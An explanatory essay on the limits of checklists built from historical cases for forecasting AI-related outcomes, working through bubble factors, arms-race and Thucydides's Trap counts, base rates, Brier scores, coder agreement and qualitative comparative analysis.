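# Using Checklists Built from Historical Cases to Forecast AI Outcomes

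## What a checklist of historical factors is, and what changes when it becomes a forecast

A case-coded checklist is a short list of factors that researchers have associated with a particular outcome, such as a war, a market crash or a treaty that held, by comparing past events. Historians, economists and political scientists build such lists to explain why similar episodes ended differently. Some analysts now apply them to artificial intelligence. The investor Kedrosky (2026), in *Framing the AI Moment, and What We Got Wrong*, traces most Western financial bubbles to one or more of four forces: government, technology, real estate and credit. On this account, the AI boom has all four, which makes it historically rare and perhaps comparable only to the railroads.

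A score of 4 out of 4 on a checklist drawn from past crashes counts the factors present, but does not by itself give the probability of another crash. The same is true of a better-known checklist, on which AI scores 8 out of 8 for bubble conditions, though both scores can sound like forecasts. The difference between a count and a probability is easiest to see in a checklist small enough to build by hand.

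### Building a list from eight invented cases

Suppose an analyst wants to know why some new technologies end in a stock-market bust and others do not. The analyst first chooses eight past technologies, some that went bust and some that did not. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, a study of technology booms, the business-school professors Goldfarb and Kirsch use racehorses to explain why both kinds are needed. If every Triple Crown winner ate more oats than vegetables, a breeder learns nothing from that without knowing what the losers ate. Their own sample therefore includes 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970, whether or not speculation followed. Kedrosky's examples are all bubbles, so they can't show how often the same forces combined without a bubble bursting. A crisis also did not require all four of his forces, since he attributes the 2008 financial crisis to two of them,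 government policy and credit.

The analyst then codes the cases. This means choosing the conditions, or factors that might matter, and marking each condition and the outcome as present or absent in every case (some researchers use finer grades for the conditions). The conditions in this invented table are whether investors could buy shares in "pure-play" firms, whose only business is the new technology; whether debt financed the construction; and whether many novices were investing.

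| Technology | Pure-play shares | Debt-funded building | Many novice investors | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | 3 | bust |
| B | yes | yes | yes | 3 | bust |
| C | yes | yes | no | 2 | bust |
| D | yes | no | yes | 2 | bust |
| E | yes | yes | no | 2 | no bust |
| F | no | yes | no | 1 | no bust |
| G | yes | no | no | 1 | no bust |
| H | no | no | no | 0 | no bust |

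Each yes or no in a real table depends on someone's judgment. Kedrosky's coding of 2008 omits real estate, although the loans were for houses, and another coder could reasonably give that crisis three out of four. The answers also depend on where the boundaries of a case are drawn. Goldfarb and Kirsch follow Charles Brush's electric arc lighting system in two cities. In Cleveland, a group of wealthy local businessmen financed it, and the shares hardly traded. In London, small investors could buy shares on two weeks' credit, and in the spring of 1882 shares in the electric companies boomed and then fell. So "electric lighting" gets a no for novice investors in Cleveland and a yes in London.

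The outcome needs to be defined independently of the factors on the checklist. Goldfarb and Kirsch define a "boom and bust episode" by prices alone, but they call it a "bubble" only if novices poured in and identifiable stories about the technology accompanied the boom. Novices and stories are also two of the four factors they offer as causes of bubbles, so some of the association between the factors and bubbles is true by definition. Using the boom and bust episode as the outcome would avoid this overlap.

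With the table filled in, the analyst looks for a pattern. Counting works well here, because a rule that labels any case scoring two or more a bust is correct for every case except E. Other researchers look for combinations of conditions instead of totals, using qualitative comparative analysis (QCA). The last step is to score a new case. If a ninth technology has pure-play shares, heavy debt and many novices, it scores three, and the rule classifies it as a bust.

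### Explanation, questions, probability

A checklist can tell an analyst different things about a new technology, depending on what the list is for. One use is to explain past cases. Goldfarb and Kirsch use four factors to explain why London had an electric bubble and Cleveland did not: uncertainty about who will profit, pure-play firms, stories that align investors' beliefs, and novice investors. They write that a bubble may fail to form when all the factors are present and may form when few of them are, so the factors are neither necessary nor sufficient.

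A list can also supply questions to ask about a new case. The classic treatment is *Thinking in Time* (1986), by the Harvard scholars Richard Neustadt and Ernest May. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) recommends their methods to today's policymakers. Officials facing a new situation sort their information into what is known, unclear and presumed. When somebody offers a historical analogy, they write down the likenesses and the differences, and May wanted at least three of each before discussion moved on. Donato's example of good practice is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when Kennedy's advisers took seriously the comparison between an American air strike and Pearl Harbor and dropped the less instructive ones with Suez and the Berlin blockade. They didn't need the analogies to yield a number. When a list is used this way, an unhelpful question wastes only a little time.

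The remaining use is to estimate the probability that a boom will end in a bust by a given date. Much more has to be right for this than for the other uses, and people can easily slide from explaining to forecasting without noticing. Maryland Today, the news service of Goldfarb and Kirsch's university, introduced their book as a help in pinpointing when a bubble is about to pop. That is a claim about the future, and it needs evidence other than how well the factors explain the past.

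### Why a good explanation may forecast badly

Philosophers once treated explanation and prediction as the same operation, as Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim did in 1948. In statistics, the usual source for the opposite view is Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010), which sets out four differences, including these three. A forecaster can rely on associations instead of causes, as long as the associations last, and often uses the data to choose a model instead of building one from theory. Prediction also looks forward to cases nobody has seen, while explanation looks back to test an existing hypothesis.

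The fourth difference is about error, and it has a formula. For a new case, the expected squared error of a prediction is

expected error = noise + bias² + estimation variance

Prediction error has three sources. Noise is the error no model can remove. Bias comes from having the wrong model. Estimation variance comes from fitting the model to one limited sample, when another sample would have given different results. An explainer tries to reduce bias to get the theory right. A forecaster wants the smallest total error, and will accept a somewhat wrong model if its estimates are steadier. Shmueli shows that a model with true factors left out can predict better than the correct one when the data are noisy, the omitted factors have weak effects, the factors are correlated, and the sample is small. Historical case sets are nearly always small and noisy, and their conditions tend to occur together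 (novices and borrowed money, for instance). So a list of eight well-argued conditions may explain the history better than a list of two but forecast worse.

Forecasters are also limited to what they can know at the time, a restriction Shmueli calls ex-ante availability. The barrel a wine was aged in helps explain why it turned out well, but can't help anyone predict its quality while the grapes are still on the vine. Checklists are prone to breaking this restriction. For example, Goldfarb and Kirsch count Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic as an event that aligned investors' beliefs, and 127 share offerings in aviation followed it. But it's hard to see how anyone could have known in the week of the landing that it would have this effect. Many striking events don't align anyone's beliefs, and the coder identifies the ones that did by looking at what happened afterward.

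Researchers seldom test their predictive claims properly. Shmueli and a colleague searched 1,072 papers published between 1990 and 2006 in two leading information-systems journals and found 52 empirical papers that made predictive claims. Only seven of those had done proper predictive modeling or testing.

### Three numbers

In-sample fit is how well a rule sorts the cases it came from. The invented rule sorts seven of eight correctly, and no rule using these three conditions could do better, because C and E have identical codes but different outcomes. If coin tosses had decided all eight outcomes, a rule fixed in advance would get seven or more right 9 times in 256, or about 3.5 percent of the time. An analyst who chose the best cut-off, from zero to four, after seeing the outcomes would do so 39 times in 256, or 15 percent. An analyst free to label each combination of yeses and noes "bust"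 or "no bust" would do so three times in four. The more an analyst searches, the more likely a good fit is to arise by chance, and the weaker it is as evidence. Statisticians call this problem overfitting. Published checklists rarely include information about how much searching the analyst did.

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which the outcome occurred. In the table it is 50 percent, but only because the analyst picked four busts and four survivors. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) gives a real base rate, drawn from Gildea's study of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. Gildea found about 200 booms that needed a physical buildout, and about 150 of them ended in a bust, a base rate of 75 percent. Those 200 booms are the reference class, the set of past cases from which the rate is calculated. If the reference class were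 all 800 technologies, the same 150 busts would give a rate of about 19 percent, not counting busts that involved no buildout.

The Brier score measures how good a set of probability forecasts was. It is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Zero is perfect, and always forecasting 50 percent scores 0.25. Suppose two of four new technologies score high on the checklist. A forecaster who trusts the list gives those two a 90 percent chance of a bust and the others 10 percent. One of the high scorers goes bust and the other three technologies do not. The squared gaps are 0.01, 0.81, 0.01 and 0.01, which average 0.21. A forecaster who instead gives all four a 25 percent chance, using a base rate from some wider reference class, gets a better score of 0.1875, although the checklist sorted three of the four cases correctly. Nearly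 all of the checklist forecaster's error comes from the 90 percent forecast for the technology that did not go bust.

### From weak tests to strong ones

Statisticians have long distrusted in-sample fit. Shmueli quotes Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey, who thought that testing a procedure on the data that produced it almost certainly overstates its performance. An out-of-sample test applies a fixed rule to cases that played no part in deriving it. Tests of checklists vary considerably in how closely they meet this standard.

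Resampling the same cases is the weakest test. In cross-validation, the analyst sets one case aside, derives the rule from the rest, tries it on the omitted case, and repeats this for every case. On the invented table, the best cut-off misclassifies E as a bust. If C or D is omitted, cut-offs of two and three do equally well on the remaining seven cases, so the final score is between five and seven out of eight, depending on how the analyst breaks the tie. This shows how much the result depends on one or two cases. But resampling cannot detect an error that affects the whole table, such as choosing conditions based on the eight known outcomes.

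It is better to fix the rule and then apply it to past cases that weren't used to derive it. For example, a rule derived from American technologies could be tested on British ones of the same period. The person coding the new cases still knows how they ended, though, and hindsight can sway a doubtful yes-or-no answer. To avoid this problem in historical research, Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the Past*, propose that historians predict what closed archives contain before they open, and publish each prediction with a level of confidence. These predictions are about the past, but the historians can't look up the answers when they make them.

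A temporal hold-out is harder still, because the test cases come later than the ones used to build the rule. Like any forecast, the rule has to hold up when markets, laws and technology change. Goldfarb and Kirsch ran this kind of test, which few makers of checklists do. They fixed their framework on the 58 older innovations, then applied it to thirty more recent technologies, including laparoscopic surgery, liquid crystal displays and the internet. But Goldfarb and Kirsch had published research on the dot-com boom before the book, so the internet was hardly a new case for them.

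Only a dated forecast, made before the outcome is known, fully rules out hindsight. It needs a probability, a deadline and a statement of what will count as the event, so that people can calculate its Brier score afterwards. Such forecasts are slow to test, and a single one proves little. If someone gives a bust a 75 percent probability, a bust should still fail to occur a quarter of the time. Showing that a checklist forecasts reliably takes a series of these forecasts, and technology booms are too infrequent to provide one quickly.

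Base rates are even harder to get for AI, because there is only one AI transition and it is still under way. People therefore turn to canals, railroads, bicycles and nuclear power, which assumes that those cases resemble AI in the respects that matter. Analysts even disagree about which factors are present in AI now. Thirteen days after Kedrosky reported that all four forces were at work, Warren and Gildea reported that AI shares two traits with past busts, pure-play shares and outside money, much of it debt. They also found that AI so far lacks another trait of past busts, building ahead of paying customers.

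## Choosing and coding the cases: arms races and rising powers

Before researchers can count how often a condition goes with an outcome, they have to decide which events are cases and what counts as a "yes." Two counts from the study of war show how much the results depend on those decisions. One covers arms races, in which rival states build up their forces against each other, and the other covers rising powers that challenge established ones. Both counts entered policy debates, and critics of both accept the arithmetic but dispute how the cases were chosen and coded.

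### Wallace's arms-race index

In *Arms Races and Escalation*, the political scientist Wallace (1979) asked whether arms races make a serious dispute between major powers more likely to end in all-out war. His cases were 99 disputes. The outcome was war or no war, and the condition was whether an arms race had come first, which he needed a way to measure.

He fitted a smooth curve to each power's arms spending, so that a single odd year would not count for much, and used the curve to calculate how fast the spending was growing. Then he multiplied together the growth rates of the two parties to a dispute. He meant the product to be high only if both had increased spending rapidly at the same time. With invented figures, two states whose spending grows by 10 percent a year score 10 × 10 = 100, but if one state's spending grows by only 1 percent, the score is 10. He counted disputes with a high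 score as following an arms race.

Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 (82 percent) became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71 (4 percent). The rule "an arms race before a dispute means war" fits the sample very well, since it is right for 91 of the 99 cases. Wallace concluded that arms races were at the very least an important early warning. He also noted the implications for SALT II, the nuclear arms treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union were then negotiating, so the finding was used as a guide to the future from the start.

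### What recoding did to the result

Multiplying growth rates doesn't do quite what Wallace wanted, because two states whose spending grows by 50 percent and 2 percent also score 100, although only one of them is racing. The political scientist Miller makes this objection in a 2025 post revisiting the debate for his statistics students. He adds a more basic one, that Wallace never published his measure and critics could not reproduce it.

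According to Miller, the two world wars supplied most of Wallace's support, because Wallace entered them pair by pair. If three allies fight three enemies, this coding counts one war as nine. Wallace even included pairs that joined a war already under way, such as the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945. These pairs aren't separate tests of whether arms races lead to war. Britain decided to fight Germany in 1914 in large part because Germany invaded France through Belgium, and Germany did that in large part because France supported Russia.

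In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Diehl (1983) changed some of Wallace's coding, rebuilt the index, and applied it to serious disputes among major powers between 1816 and 1970. The disputes came from the Correlates of War Project, a database of wars and lesser conflicts. Only 25 percent of the disputes that followed a mutual buildup became wars, and almost 77 percent of the wars did not follow one. Diehl also checked whether the nineteenth and twentieth centuries differed and whether one-sided buildups mattered, and still found no real link between buildups and war.

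Miller reprints Diehl's table as 3 wars in 13 disputes with an arms race and 9 in 73 without, which doesn't match the percentages in Diehl's summary. Swapping the table's rows and columns gives 3 in 12 and 10 in 74, which matches exactly, so Miller seems to have transposed the table when copying it. The usual test statistic is 1.06 either way, and the conclusion doesn't change. The table below uses the counts that match Diehl's percentages.

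| Researcher | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 19 |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) | 1.9 |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 3.2 |
| Miller | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) | 2.6 |

The third row comes from Sample (1997), *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, which tried to settle the argument by combining the arms-race measures of two of Wallace's critics, Diehl and Horn, with the different lists of disputes. Sample found that arms races were associated with escalation to war whichever measure and list she used. Leaving out the contested pairs from the world wars changed the results little, and not in the direction the critics had assumed.

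The row in the table applies Diehl's index to a larger set of disputes. If arms races had no connection with war, about 6.4 of the 31 wars in that set should have followed one (31 × 53 ÷ 257), but 14 did. A chi-squared test, which adds up such gaps between observed and expected counts, gives about a 3 in 10,000 chance of a mismatch this large if there were no link. The same test on Diehl's own table gives roughly 3 in 10, which is why he found no relationship. Yet 25 percent of his arms races ended in war, close to the 26 percent in Sample's table. He had only 12 arms races, so a 95 percent interval around his rate runs from about 9 to 53 percent, and his failure to find a link was weak evidence that none existed.

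Sample also lengthened the period in which a war could count. Many of the disputes that Wallace and Diehl had counted as arms races without a war were between countries that fought each other within five years. Counting these wars is reasonable, but it changes the outcome from "this dispute became a war" to "these countries were soon at war." A longer window includes more wars, with or without an arms race, so the comparison is fair only if the disputes without arms races get the same five years.

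Miller's re-analysis, the largest of the four, covers 2,324 confrontations between strategic rivals and counts a confrontation as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people. The condition is a mutual military buildup that had begun before the confrontation and was still going on. Miller is still adjusting the buildup measure, so he asks readers not to use it uncritically. The confrontations also aren't independent. The first rows of the data include seven between the United States and Cuba from 1960 to 1986, which the chi-squared test treats as unrelated events.

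So an association survives, though a much weaker one than Wallace's. War was more common after arms races in all four tables, and about three times as common in the two biggest. But an arms race is still a poor basis for predicting war. In Miller's data, predicting war after every arms race and no war otherwise is right in 2,069 of 2,324 cases, or 89 percent, while always predicting no war is right in 91 percent. The gap is wider in Sample's table, at 78 percent against 88. Most disputes end without war even after an arms race, and 180 of the 200 wars in Miller's data had no mutual buildup before them.

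It is also unclear whether arms races help cause the wars they are associated with. *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (Crescenzi and Diehl 1998), a reply to Sample, called for tests of whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. It would be spurious if, for example, a territorial dispute led two states both to arm and to fight, but the arming itself had no effect. Miller leans toward the view that states usually arm because relations are already bad, and that arming then makes relations worse by feeding mistrust and strengthening the hawks at home. A forecaster can tolerate some of this uncertainty, because an arms race can be a warning sign of war without being a cause. The uncertainty matters more to a government deciding whether to stop an arms race to prevent a war.

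All four tables also include only cases where a dispute occurred, so they leave out any pair of states that armed, frightened each other and avoided one. The tables can show how often an arms race precedes escalation once a dispute has begun, but not whether arms races make disputes rarer. The old case for arming, "if you want peace, prepare for war," is partly a claim that arming does this, because strong and evenly matched rivals avoid confrontations in the first place.

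### Allison's sixteen rivalries

The second count is simpler and much better known. Graham Allison, a Harvard professor, popularized the term "Thucydides's Trap" for the danger that arises when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. The Greek historian Thucydides attributed the Peloponnesian War to the growth of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, compiled by Allison's research project at Harvard, lists sixteen such rivalries over five hundred years, twelve of which ended in war. The four that did not were Portugal and Spain in the 1490s, Britain and the United States around 1900, the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War, and Britain and France facing a reunified Germany.

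According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, the team read broad histories and political science surveys, noted every case they identified of competition between major rising and ruling powers, and compared these cases with leading accounts of each episode. Where historians differed significantly, the team used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle the question. It defines war as a conflict that kills at least 1,000 people a year. It uses "rise" and "rule" as history books conventionally do because, it writes, there is no agreed measure of national power.

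That leaves the key condition loose. In a note defending the choice of the Cold War as a case, the Belfer Center explains that the rising power need only be "at least somewhat rising," and that its rise must be enough to frighten the ruling power. Many rivalries might qualify by that standard. The standard also makes the ruling power's fear a condition for inclusion, and that fear is supposed to be what leads to war.

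Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent applied a stricter rule to a closely related question, using only economic output to identify great powers in decline since 1870. In their 2011 study, which the Belfer Center summarized, a great power is in "acute relative decline" if it falls in the world ranking by share of production and the change lasts five years or more. They found 18 such cases, and in 11 to 15 of them the declining power retrenched, meaning it cut back its commitments or spending. The study draws on some of the same history as Allison's but supports a much calmer view of decline.

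Anyone with the same figures can repeat MacDonald and Parent's coding, but their rule misses things that people at the time thought important. In *Decline or Renewal?*, a review of their later book, Zelikow (2019) points out that the list had shrunk from 18 cases to 16 and that none of them was American or Chinese. By output ranking, China did not decline during the Great Leap Forward, when tens of millions starved. Zelikow would have preferred an openly subjective list of times when a country's leaders debated its decline. He thinks MacDonald and Parent's argument would hold up even if such a list had three times as many cases. His list would capture the beliefs that leaders act on, but it would be harder to check than theirs.

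### How many cases are there?

The Belfer Center lists 14 rivalries under review for a second phase. Seven ended in war, including Sweden against Russia and Austria against Prussia in the eighteenth century. Seven did not, including the Soviet Union against China and Japan against China. Adding all 14 would bring the count to 19 wars in 30 cases, or 63 percent. Adding only the wars would give 19 in 23, or 83 percent, and adding only the peaceful cases would give 12 in 23, or 52 percent. A researcher could defend many selections that produce rates between those two.

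The Center answers the charge of cherry-picking by saying that it tried to find every case rather than take a sample, so selection bias can't arise. This works only if the list is complete, and the Center describes the file as open and invites readers to suggest more cases. Its defenders could answer that the second phase deliberately reaches beyond major powers, to rivalries such as North and South Korea, which explains some of the candidates. It is harder to explain why Sweden would count as a major power when it fought the Hapsburgs in the seventeenth century but not when it fought Russia in the eighteenth.

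The list of cases depends on who compiles it. A replication by students and faculty at New York University, last updated in September 2025, used the same question, variables, methods and literature as the Harvard project but found 21 cases instead of 16. The team then dropped three that it thought were about religion or dynastic succession and so had little bearing on the United States and China. NYU counts 12 of the remaining 18 as wars, or 67 percent. Removing the same kind of case from Harvard's list leaves 10 wars in 14 cases, or 71 percent.

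Those two figures look reassuringly close, though the choice of which cases to cut is debatable. NYU's version of the Harvard list keeps Sweden's war against the Hapsburgs, in which King Gustavus Adolphus raised money as the champion of Protestantism. It also keeps Portugal and Spain, which avoided war partly because both crowns feared excommunication by the pope. The team finds it more reassuring that, in both lists, neither of the two cases from the most recent period, which it calls the rules-based order, led to direct war. That is encouraging but weak evidence, since two cases without a war are compatible with almost any rate of war.

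The lists can also be much shorter. The political scientist Steve Chan made the most thorough case against the Trap in a 2020 book, also called *Thucydides's Trap?*. DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020) debated the book in *Roundtable XII-2*. Chan describes the American overtaking of Britain, which ended peacefully, as the one clear power transition in history. Jack Levy, one of the reviewers, would add England's replacement of the Dutch Republic in the seventeenth century, which took several wars, and France's replacement of Spain on the continent. So specialists who know the same history have counted one, three, sixteen or twenty-one cases.

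Chan also objects that the Trap explains war by a single cause, neglects the choices leaders make, and has no precise measure of power. He argues that power shifts are neither necessary nor sufficient for war. That is correct but, as Levy points out, power shifts could still have a strong tendency to lead to war. Levy also criticizes Allison for treating the First World War as a contest between Britain and Germany, since the naval race between them was basically over by 1911 or 1912 and the rising power that most worried German leaders in 1914 was Russia. On that reading the case still ends in war, but Germany is the threatened power rather than the rising one.

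The most serious gap in Allison's list is that it includes no great powers that faced each other without a power shift, so nobody can tell from 12 wars in 16 cases whether a rising challenger makes war more likely. Wallace could compare his 28 disputes with an arms race to 71 without one. The Belfer Center reports that only six of the 95 wars between states since 1816 meet its criteria, so most wars, many of them between smaller states, had other origins. To complete the comparison, someone would need to count the rivalries without a power shift that stayed peaceful.

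### The interval around 12 of 16

Suppose the list were perfect. Sixteen cases would still leave a good deal of uncertainty about the underlying rate, meaning the share of wars in an endless series of similar rivalries. One standard way to express this, the Wilson interval, keeps every possible rate *p* that is reasonably compatible with 12 wars in 16:

|12/16 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/16)

The left side is the distance between the observed rate and a possible true rate, *p*. The square root is the typical error with 16 cases, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95 percent confidence. The values of *p* that satisfy the inequality run from about 51 to about 90 percent, so even on generous assumptions, there is too little evidence to tell whether the true rate is close to even or very high.

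The assumptions are generous because the formula treats the 16 cases as separate draws, and they overlap. The Second World War supplies two of the twelve wars, one for Germany and one for Japan. The Hapsburgs appear in three cases, first as the rising power and then twice as the ruling one. The first two of these are connected, since France's defeated king, Francis I, sought an alliance with the Ottoman sultan against the Hapsburgs. If the 16 cases carried only as much information as eight independent ones, the interval would widen to about 41 to 93 percent.

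Hand-picking cases is worse than overlap because it can shift the middle of the interval as well as change its width, and no formula can correct for it without information about the cases that were left out. The formula also assumes that the next rivalry will be like the earlier ones, but most of the sixteen took place in Europe before nuclear weapons existed.

Allison accepts part of this. The Belfer Center answers seven common criticisms, one of which is that the data set is too small to support claims about regularities. It replies "Agreed" and says that the purpose is "not to propose iron laws or create a data set for statisticians." In *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, Hanania contrasts this reply with Allison's 2015 article in *The Atlantic*, which stated that "judging by the historical record, war is more likely than not." Hanania's argument is stronger, because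 few critics were asking for an iron law, and "more likely than not" is a claim about probability that the historical record can support only through the count of cases.

### Choosing and coding with the ending in view

Researchers select on the outcome when the way an event ended affects whether they include it. The crudest version is to collect only wars and see what they have in common. Allison's file avoids this, since a quarter of its cases ended peacefully. A milder version is harder to avoid because historians write more about rivalries that ended in war than about those that faded away. The surveys the Belfer Center consulted include books called *War in the Modern Great Power System* and *The Struggle for Mastery in Europe*. Suppose, for illustration, that 24 rivalries since 1500 fit the definition and half led to war. If historians had covered all 12 wars but only four of the 12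 peaceful rivalries, a careful team would find war in 12 of 16 cases, or 75 percent, when the true rate was 50 percent.

Knowing how a case ended can also affect how a coder marks its conditions. Power transition theory, an older academic theory related to Allison's idea, holds that a rising state is dangerous only if it is dissatisfied with the existing order. Its supporters say Britain and the United States stayed at peace because the Americans were satisfied, and Levy finds this plausible. But researchers haven't agreed on how to measure satisfaction, though they have tried using the similarity of two states' alliances and how much it costs a state to borrow. Chan notes the tension between the two countries during the American Civil War and again in the Venezuelan boundary crisis of 1895–96. If they had fought in 1896, coders would surely list those episodes as signs of dissatisfaction.

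A mechanical rule offers some protection against hindsight. Wallace computed his index from spending figures, and knowing whether a war followed doesn't change a growth rate. But someone had to choose the formula, the cut-off and the disputes, and Wallace knew how the disputes had ended. When a judgment can't be reduced to a formula, a project could keep hindsight out by giving coders only documents from before each crisis, with names and dates removed. Most coders would still recognize the Spanish Armada, but the method might work for lesser-known disputes.

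A second coder is a cheaper safeguard. Two people code the same cases separately and compare results. The share of cases on which they agree is misleading by itself, because people who say "yes" most of the time will often agree by accident. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, is

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two coders might judge the same 20 rivalries and each find that 16 involve a rising power. If they agree on 14 of the yeses and two of the noes, their agreement is 80 percent. Chance alone would produce 68 percent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of zero means agreement no better than chance, and one means perfect agreement, so these coders are not close to sharing a definition.

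The Belfer Center's referee book is used to decide which historian to follow, but it doesn't show whether a second reader would code the cases the same way. The NYU replication is the closest thing to a test of that. The two teams agreed on at most 76 percent of the rivalries that either included, and that assumes all 16 Harvard cases are among NYU's 21. The NYU team had also seen Harvard's list, so an independent group might have agreed less. Part of the problem, as the NYU team notes, is that the Center never turned "rising" and "ruling" into formal measures. The team also objects to using war as the outcome. It would prefer to code the quality of relations between the two states, but that would require even more judgment.

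### Does competition over AI count as an arms race?

The war rates in these tables, 82 percent from Wallace and 21 percent from Miller, don't fit the competition between the United States and China, even if a reader calls it an "AI arms race." Each figure depends on a specific definition of "arms race."

Wallace's data counted an arms race only if two states' military spending grew rapidly at the same time and a serious dispute between them followed. Much of the competition over AI is between companies that build models and data centers, and Wallace's index would miss their spending because it is not in any defense budget. American and Chinese military budgets could also both grow fast enough to pass the growth test because of spending on ships, missiles and everything else, even if neither country had any AI. Miller doubts that the old measures suit the present, since a modern race won't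 show up simply in expenditures, manpower or boats. Crescenzi and Diehl were already asking for less reliance on spending data in 1998.

An analyst could widen the definition of an arms race to include computer chips, military software or government support for AI companies. This may well describe the rivalry better, but the old rates would no longer apply, because nobody has coded past disputes that way and most of them took place when there was nothing comparable to code. The analyst would have to build a new table and would run into every problem that Wallace and Diehl had.

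The 21 percent figure is the share of confrontations after a mutual buildup that became wars. Even if the present case matched the historical ones perfectly, a forecaster who wanted the chance that an arms race leads to war by some date would also need to estimate how many confrontations the two countries will have, and whether nuclear weapons make each one less likely to escalate.

AI competition meets Allison's definition much more easily. The Belfer Center allows a power to be dominant in a single domain, as Britain was at sea, and has invited cases from domains such as air and space. AI could be another. China would then need only to be "at least somewhat rising" in AI and the United States to be afraid. A condition this easy to meet does little to separate dangerous rivalries from safe ones. Allison's warning about the United States and China also covers their whole relationship rather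 than AI specifically, and its time frame is only "the decades ahead." He briefed National Security Council staff on it at the White House in April 2017.

Others have read the same history differently. NYU expects any conflict between the two countries to take the form of economic pressure, cyber operations or a new cold war, with a proxy war as the worst case. Hanania finds that power shifts since the middle of the twentieth century, such as China's overtaking of Japan and Russia, did not lead to war, and would rather start from what each side wants. Chan worries that the forecast could help cause the war it describes, because officials who expect a conflict will treat every Chinese advance as hostile. That would include advances in AI.

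J. Patrick Rhamey, another reviewer of Chan's book, defends the theory by arguing that research on power transitions now extends well beyond Allison's sixteen cases to smaller states and regional rivalries. He says this research consistently finds that war is more likely between states of roughly equal strength, especially if one of them is dissatisfied. This claim is more modest than Allison's and rests on more cases. To use it for AI, however, a forecaster would have to judge how close the United States and China are in overall power and how dissatisfied China is with the present order, and Chan and his reviewers disagree about both.

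Allison replies that the case file was never meant to show that war is inevitable. Four of the rivalries ended without war, and officials can ask how. Spain and Portugal, for instance, both feared the pope's displeasure, but they still had to renegotiate his first proposal before they signed a treaty. Washington and Beijing have no comparable authority to arbitrate their claims over AI.

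## How qualitative comparative analysis turns cases into a rule

The counts of arms races and rising powers each related war to a single condition. Most checklists have several conditions, and their makers usually think these work together. Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), which the sociologist Charles Ragin introduced in 1987, is a method for studying combinations of conditions. Rubinson and Ragin (2025), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis for Qualitative Field Research*, consider it ideal for 10 to 50 cases, which is often too many to keep in mind at once and too few for most statistical techniques. A bibliography of the method lists almost 2,500 publications.

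A QCA study ends with a rule that a particular outcome occurs when certain conditions occur together. Because the rule reads like a forecast, it matters how researchers arrive at it and whether it holds for cases they didn't study.

### From cases to a truth table

A researcher starts with an outcome and collects cases in which it could have occurred, whether or not it did. The next step, calibration, is to score how far each case belongs to a set such as "rich countries" or "elderly people." In Rubinson and Ragin's example, people over 79 are fully in the set of elderly people and score 1, people under 60 score 0, and the rest score in between. Crisp sets allow only scores of 0 and 1, while fuzzy sets also allow scores in between. A case that scores 0.5, the crossover point, is as much in the set as out of it.

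The cut-offs have to come from knowledge of the subject, but exact values are often hard to defend. *Fuzzy Sets on Shaky Ground* (Krogslund, Choi and Poertner, 2015) illustrates this with 199 countries ranked by income per head in 2005. Ten countries, including Hungary and Saudi Arabia, lie within 10 percent of the mean, and twelve others, including Ecuador and Montenegro, lie within 10 percent of the median, so most analysts would struggle to say exactly where "rich" begins.

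The researcher then sorts the cases into a truth table, which has one row for every possible combination of conditions. With *k* conditions there are 2^k rows, so three conditions give eight. A case with fuzzy scores goes into the row it mostly belongs to, so scores of 0.51 and 0.99 on a condition are treated the same. Rutten (2025), in *Making degreeness count in QCA*, points out that fuzziness therefore plays no role in the step that produces the rule.

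The table below uses real data that Hug's *Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (2013) took from earlier work by Ragin and others. The outcome is a strong welfare state. The four conditions are a strong left party, strong unions, a corporatist system (in which unions, employers and the government negotiate together) and a socially homogeneous population. The data cover sixteen countries, which fall into seven of the sixteen possible combinations of conditions.

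| Left party | Unions | Corporatist | Homogeneous | Countries | Strong welfare state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | Austria, Denmark, Finland, Norway, Sweden | yes |
| no | yes | yes | yes | Ireland | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | no | Belgium | yes |
| no | no | yes | no | Germany, Netherlands, Switzerland | no |
| no | yes | no | no | New Zealand | no |
| no | no | no | yes | Japan | no |
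| no | no | no | no | Australia, Canada, France, United States | no |

Two measures describe how well a combination of conditions goes with the outcome. In both, *x* is a case's membership in the combination, meaning its lowest score on any of the conditions, and *y* is the case's membership in the outcome.

consistency = Σ min(x, y) ÷ Σ x

coverage = Σ min(x, y) ÷ Σ y

With crisp sets, consistency is the share of cases with the combination that had the outcome, and coverage is the share of cases with the outcome that had the combination. With fuzzy sets, each case has a score from 0 to 1 for how fully it fits the combination (*x*) and the outcome (*y*). Suppose three cases have *x* scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 and *y* scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7. The smaller scores from each case add up to 1.5. Dividing by the total of the *x* scores gives a consistency of 1.5 ÷ 1.7, or 0.88, and dividing by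 the total of the *y* scores gives a coverage of 1.5 ÷ 2.0, or 0.75. Rohlfing (2020) shows that the formula weights cases differently in crisp and fuzzy analyses, so the choice of set type can change the result.

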